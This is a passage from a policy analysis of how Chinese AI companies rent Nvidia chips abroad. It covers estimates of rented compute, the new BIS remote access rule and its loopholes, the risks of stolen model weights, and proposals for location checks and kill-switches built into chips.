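Another Moonshot deal, which the company disputes, would give the United States no such leverage. Financing documents that Bloomberg obtained describe an August contract to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in Qingyang, in western China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports a price of $64.8 million, which Bloomberg put at roughly 350% above the going US rate. Moonshot says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner, a distributor of DJI drones. The contract came after K3's release, so these servers can't have trained it. At the usual eight chips per server, they hold only 256.

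If the documents are accurate, a Chinese company was willing to pay about four and a half times the American price for chips inside China even though it could still legally rent them abroad. It may have wanted faster connections to its users or protection from being cut off. This is commercially a rental, but it is as hard for Washington to monitor or stop as a sale because the chips and their owner are both in China.

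### How much compute China rents

No government agency or cloud provider publishes a total for the computing power Chinese companies rent. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that it is between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses the computing power of different chips as a number of H100s.

For the upper figure, she started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. Subtracting sales to China and to companies that don't rent out chips left 16 million, and subtracting the capacity that American frontier laboratories use left 11 million. She then looked more closely at the smaller buyers and lowered the total to 9 million. China would be renting that much only if its companies had rented every chip on the market.

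The lower figure, 670,000, adds up the rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the truth is probably close to it. She cites a ChinaTalk simulation that produced an estimate of about 1 million. Journalists probably missed some deals, so 670,000 may be too low, but there is little reason to take 9 million seriously.

What this adds to China's own compute depends on how much China has, which is also uncertain:

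- King estimates that rented chips could already be adding more than 60%, which implies that China owns at most about 1.1 million H100-equivalents.
- Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That makes the total about 2 million, and the rented chips would add another third.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* arrives at about 2.8 million by adding up supply, and ChinaTalk's separate estimate from demand is almost the same. Against that total, the rented chips come to about a quarter.

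Smuggling probably explains much of the gap between the first two. Epoch AI's figures imply that China obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally or from its own factories, which is close to King's implied base. On these estimates, China rents about as much American compute as it smuggles. But Epoch AI's 90% range for smuggling is 290,000 to 1.6 million, so the match may be a coincidence.

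Chinese companies have also been able to rent better chips than they could buy. The best Nvidia chip they can buy with a licence is the H200, which computes about as fast as an H100. King points out that they could rent Blackwells, and later their successor, Rubin, with no cap on the number. The remote access rule now requires a licence for large clusters, but it does not undo the training that Chinese companies have already done.

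A B200 does about 2.25 times as much computing as an H200, so a company that rents 1,000 B200s gets as much compute in 16 to 21 months as it would from owning 1,000 H200s for three to four years. If the chips offered for rent are a generation newer than those sold, the provider has less time to notice a problem before the renter has used as much compute as a buyer would get from the older chips.

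### Stolen weights

A thief who takes an American company's model weights skips training and needs chips only to run the model. Chip policy can't prevent the theft, but it affects what the thief can do afterwards.

A thief with its own chips can run a stolen model without outsiders knowing. Selling chips to China adds to this danger mainly by letting it run more copies, because it already has enough chips to run a stolen model. Twenty-four H200s have enough memory to hold a model as large as K3 at one byte per parameter. Several Chinese internet companies have received about 10,000 H200s each, enough for some 400 copies, and smugglers have brought in many more chips. Extra copies would matter little if the thief wanted to find a few software vulnerabilities, but a lot if it wanted to use the model across an economy or an army. Renting doesn't add to this danger unless the provider's chips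 go missing.

A thief without enough chips of its own could load the stolen model onto rented ones. The provider might notice a transfer of several terabytes, or compare the file with a digital fingerprint supplied by the American developer. Small changes to the weights would defeat a simple fingerprint, and encryption would hide the file's contents. Metering would still show that the customer was running a large model, but not whose model it was. Open models make a stolen one harder to identify, because the customer can claim to be running an open model such as K3.

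Renting creates the risk that a thief will run stolen model weights without needing more chips of its own. Chip for chip, renting is still less dangerous than selling, because the thief has to put the weights on someone else's machine, where an intelligence agency may find them and the provider can shut the model down. Shutting it down doesn't recover the weights, and the thief can load its copy somewhere else.

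American developers also risk having their own model weights stolen when they store them in foreign data centres to serve customers nearby. Staff there may be easier to bribe or coerce, and the buildings and networks may be less secure. Selling chips to China has little effect on this risk. Renting can increase it indirectly if Chinese demand pays for data centres where American developers later place their models, or if Chinese customers use the same networks as those models. Developers can avoid the problem by keeping their most valuable models in the United States, though distant users would get somewhat slower responses.

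Data centres can also limit how fast data leaves. Sending out a million tokens per second takes only about four megabytes per second, and at that rate 2.8 terabytes of model weights would take eight days to leak, which gives guards time to notice. Confidential computing also helps by encrypting the weights so that even the staff who run the machines can't read them. But it would also hide a stolen model from a provider looking for one. A provider that rents to Chinese customers and also stores American models would want confidential computing for the American models but have reason to refuse it to the Chinese customers.

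## Who can cut off access, how fast and at what cost

A cloud provider can end a customer's access in minutes by disabling the account, and can rent the same chips to someone else that day. Getting the provider to cut off access takes longer, and how much longer depends on who owns the data centre and which country it is in.

### Who holds the switch

If the Chinese company rents its 1,000 H100s from an American provider in Virginia, American courts can reach the provider, its staff and the chips. A lawful order to disconnect the customer would probably take effect within days, but finding a law to base the order on would be difficult. Export controls apply to goods that leave the country, and Tan points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States isn't an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The president could use emergency economic powers instead, as the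 Treasury does when it bars Americans from dealing with a sanctioned company.

American companies may cut off access even when it is unclear whether the law requires it. The commerce secretary told the AI developer Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to foreign nationals anywhere. According to IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, it was uncertain whether the letter covered people who only used the models over the internet, but Anthropic shut off access. The letter was about models, not chips, but Anthropic's response suggests that an American cloud provider would also cut off access before disputing such an order.

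An American provider that runs chips in Malaysia can still cut off access and is still subject to American law. Oracle's rentals to ByteDance in South-East Asia are the largest known example. BIS also has some power over these chips because it can attach conditions to their export licences. Tan notes that BIS had this power for years and did not use it to restrict remote access. The Malaysian government could object to an order from Washington, but to block it, it would have to persuade an American company to defy its own government.

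A Malaysian or Japanese provider that has bought American chips decides for itself whether to cut off a customer. BIS claims authority over the chips wherever they go, so the provider may be breaking American law if it ignores an order, but its managers and machines are outside the reach of American courts, so Washington has to rely on threats. It can refuse the provider future chips or put it on the Entity List, as it did with Megaspeed. The threat is serious for a provider that wants the next generation of Nvidia chips, but weak if the provider already has all the chips it needs for a seven-year contract. Tencent's deal in Japan belongs in this group, as would any deal between Moonshot and the European providers it has reportedly approached.

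| Who runs the chips, and where | Who can disconnect the customer | Washington's legal means | If the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US provider in the US | An American company | Emergency powers and sanctions | Fines and court orders |
| US provider abroad | An American company | The same, plus export licences and the remote access rule | Fines and court orders, perhaps against the host country's wishes |
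| Foreign provider abroad | A foreign company | Export licences and the remote access rule | No more chips, Entity List, pressure on the host country |

### The gap in export law

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government control the export, re-export and in-country transfer of items. A customer that uses a chip over the internet doesn't receive an item. BIS reached this conclusion about cloud computing in an advisory opinion of January 2009 and confirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that since November 2023 the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company has needed a licence to have advanced chips shipped to it. But until November 2026 it could rent thousands of them nearby without a licence.

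The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Introl's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A companion bill was waiting for a Senate vote at the end of July, and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a "meaningful chance" of becoming law, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. In mid-November, ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reported that the bill had passed the House but mentioned no Senate vote.

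Passing the act wouldn't by itself cut off anyone's access, because BIS would still have to write regulations specifying which chips, customers and uses need a licence. The Senate text would give BIS authority only over infrastructure as a service, where the customer rents the machines and installs its own software. IAPS thinks this is too narrow, because a Chinese developer could train the same model on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the software too. The House text appears to cover finished software as well, which could give BIS clear authority over foreigners' access to American AI models.

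The act would give BIS the export authority it lacks for data centres in the United States. It would also make foreign providers' legal duty clearer, but Washington would enforce that duty with the same threats as now.

### What the remote access rule requires

The administration acted before the Senate did. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November. It still regulates the movement of chips, but whether a company needs a licence now depends on whom the chips will serve. A company needs one to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS will decide applications case by case rather than ban these transactions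 outright.

The rule also reaches some chips that are already abroad. If a data centre begins to serve such customers after its chips have arrived, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change. A data centre that was serving them before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it will "face future export restrictions". Under that wording, the data centre risks losing later shipments but is not ordered to disconnect the customer. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls the rule's position on the legality of earlier deployments "significant but contestable", so some providers may well challenge it.

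The new control requires no licence for computing power used for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. This exception could be large, because ByteDance and Alibaba run some of the biggest recommender systems in the world. The same chips can train a language model, and a provider that doesn't look at its customer's code would have to infer from power use and network traffic that the customer had switched.

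The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final user is, because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion there. As Stan noted, companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, but they still need a licence to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The exemption makes it easier for American providers than for local ones to expand in these countries, which over time should increase the number of chips to which American companies can cut off access. The requirement doesn't cover Japan or Europe, where a local provider can still buy chips without a licence unless the seller knows they will serve Chinese customers on a large scale.

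The rule does not appear to cover data centres in the United States. It applies to data centres "wherever located", but only an export, a re-export or an in-country transfer triggers it, and in export law an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country. When Amazon installs a chip in Virginia, none of these occurs. Chinese companies can therefore still rent chips there. Tan expected this to become more attractive if Washington restricted only foreign data centres.

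### How much fits under the threshold

The threshold for a significant volume is 12 million units of aggregate TPP, which is about 758 H100s or H200s (at 15,824 each) or 333 B200s.

A cluster of 333 B200s is small. On the assumptions used earlier for Kimi K3, it would need about two years to do the model's main training run. But the 333-chip limit applies separately to each data centre, or to each group of "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A customer could rent 333 B200s at each of seven unlinked sites and have as many chips as INF Tech used in Indonesia, without needing a licence at any of them. To match Tencent's 15,000, it would need 46 sites.

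Splitting an order this way still suits inference better than a single large training run, which would require the seven sites to exchange results constantly. That might turn them into linked data centres, though it could be hard to say whether they are linked if the customer makes the connections itself and the seven providers don't know about one another.

The threshold's effect also depends on whether BIS counts Chinese customers at the same site together. Wiley's alert describes computing power supplied to "an entity" headquartered in China, while Morrison Foerster's refers to "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, one large data centre could serve dozens of Chinese start-ups with 333 B200s each, and a single developer could use front companies to pose as several of them. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of counting towards it to be key issues in the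 public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

### How fast Washington can act

A customer that already has a big cluster can do a lot of training in ninety days. Tencent's 15,000 B200s could do a training run the size of K3's in about 16 days, so they could finish five before the deadline. A customer that expects BIS to refuse a licence has reason to train as much as it can before then and copy the weights. It can also look for other chips in that time.

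The 90 days came after a much longer delay. The deadline falls 15 months after the Wall Street Journal reported INF Tech's arrangement in November 2025. If INF Tech's chips are B200s and it uses them for training throughout, they will have done about 8 × 10²⁵ operations by the deadline, roughly four times the estimate for K3's main run. Washington needed the time to decide that it objected and to find a legal basis, not to detect the arrangement.

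Politics can also delay a decision when the evidence is stronger. In November, when asked about tension between the Treasury and Commerce departments over Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick may have held back restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" with China. ABC News reported the remark on the day the new rule came out, as Trump was leaving for Asia to meet Xi Jinping for the third time in 2026. The case for renting assumes that officials will cut off access when a danger appears, but those officials also want a trade truce.

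In an emergency the government can be much quicker. It issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], 2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Bypassing the bureau may have saved time, but it still has to process the licences and catch the providers that don't apply.

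There is little evidence yet of how providers will respond. One day after the rule took effect, Bessent said that China's remote access "has been curtailed", but existing services still had almost three months to get a licence, so he can't have been basing this on what providers did at the deadline. Better evidence will come from whether foreign providers apply for a licence by 17 February, drop their Chinese customers or carry on without one, and whether BIS then refuses chips to those that carry on.

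### Long contracts and a lever that may work only once

RAND's commentary counted each rental renewal as a chance to bargain, but much of South-East Asia's new capacity is under contracts of five to seven years. A Chinese company that buys chips has to buy new ones once or twice in seven years, while one with a seven-year contract has nothing to renew in that time. Renting gives more frequent leverage than selling only if the contracts are short or the government is willing to interrupt them.

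Interrupting a contract costs the provider its expected income, which it may have borrowed against to buy the chips. The loss is small while chips are scarce, because other customers are waiting. In a glut, it could bankrupt a small provider, whose government would complain to Washington. BIS could solve part of this problem by granting licences under the new rule for a year at a time. Every provider would then know in advance that its Chinese contracts might end, and Washington would get the regular bargaining that RAND described.

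Tan reports another argument for restraint, that the government can cut off access "only once". The threat of a cut-off has value as long as Chinese companies depend on rented chips. After a general cut-off they will find other suppliers, and the threat will lose its value. This argument is persuasive against a ban on the whole country, but less so against cutting off individual customers. Washington could disconnect one developer for working with the Chinese army and leave the rest connected, and the others would then take the threat more seriously.

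Waiting is also risky, because cutting off access can't undo training that has already taken place. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026), by a visiting fellow at CNAS, argues that on any day access continues, China may develop capabilities that threaten American security. Whether to wait therefore depends on how dangerous the models trained in the meantime are. A Chinese model close to the frontier makes Heim and Egan's 2023 case for waiting harder to defend.

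Tan also describes how restricting rentals could increase American leverage. A Chinese company that can rent Blackwells in Japan has little reason to make concessions for a licence to buy H200s. The licence would be worth more to the company if it couldn't rent Blackwells.

### Substitution, retaliation and host countries

A customer that knows its supply can be cut off will prepare. It may keep its most important work on chips in China, as Moonshot's disputed contract in Qingyang would suggest, or spread its rentals over several countries. The developers Washington would most want to cut off have the strongest reason to prepare, so a cut-off may hurt them less than their current use of rented chips implies. Tan warns that limits on cloud rentals could also speed up China's drive for its own chips. Beijing was already pushing its companies towards domestic chips when they could rent freely,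 so the added effect is probably modest.

Retaliation is a more immediate cost. In 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to companies majority-owned by listed ones, and China's commerce ministry responded with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, though American tariffs were also a reason. Both sides suspended their measures in the truce that followed. Tan puts China's share of the world's magnet manufacturing at 93%, and American weapons makers need the magnets. The Institute for Security and Technology says Beijing can also exert pressure by approving some chip imports and not others. In November 2026 China again warned of countermeasures.

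China can also retaliate if the United States refuses to sell it chips, so the risk of retaliation is no reason to prefer selling to renting. But that risk does reduce the main advantage of renting, which is that access can be cut off. If cutting off a large Chinese customer could lead China to withhold magnets from American factories, a president will do it only in a serious crisis, and most of the smaller violations that customer checks find will go unpunished.

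Host countries have their own objections. Tan expects customer checks and limits on use to lose them revenue and business relationships, and to extend American authority over buildings on their soil. The new rule singles out four South-East Asian countries and Brazil. It also lists penalties for any country that tolerates evasion, including import restrictions and stricter licensing of its chips. These governments still have reasons to cooperate. American cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and China can't yet export enough chips to replace Nvidia's. If China becomes able to, Washington's position will weaken, and the contracts providers are signing now may still be running then.

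### Switches built into the chips

If a seller could switch off a chip after delivery, selling would share the main advantage of renting. Checking the chip's location is a separate, simpler idea. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. A chip in Johor can answer a server in Singapore almost at once, but from Shanghai, 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 38 milliseconds. The owner can make a chip look further away by delaying the answer, but can't make it look nearer without copying the key.

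Location checks would help against smuggling. They would not detect a Chinese company using a chip in Johor over the internet, because the chip is where it should be. They would only confirm that a chip sold lawfully to a buyer in Shanghai is there.

The manufacturer could build a chip it sells to stop working unless it receives a new signed permit every few months. This would make selling more like renting, because access would end unless it was renewed. It would work even if the owner disconnected the chip from the internet, since the chip would still stop without a new permit. But a skilled owner might find a way around the lock, and a thief who stole the signing key could issue permits or withhold them from everyone. The Chinese government has held up imports of H200s without such a lock, so it seems unlikely to welcome chips that the US government can turn off.

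Congress is considering only the more modest idea of tracking chips. ABC News reports that the bills before the Senate in November included a proposal for the Commerce Department to track AI chips so that they don't reach unauthorised places. Tracking would make diversion easier to detect, but it would not let the United States disable a chip it had agreed to sell. The H200s already in China were sold without a switch that would allow this.
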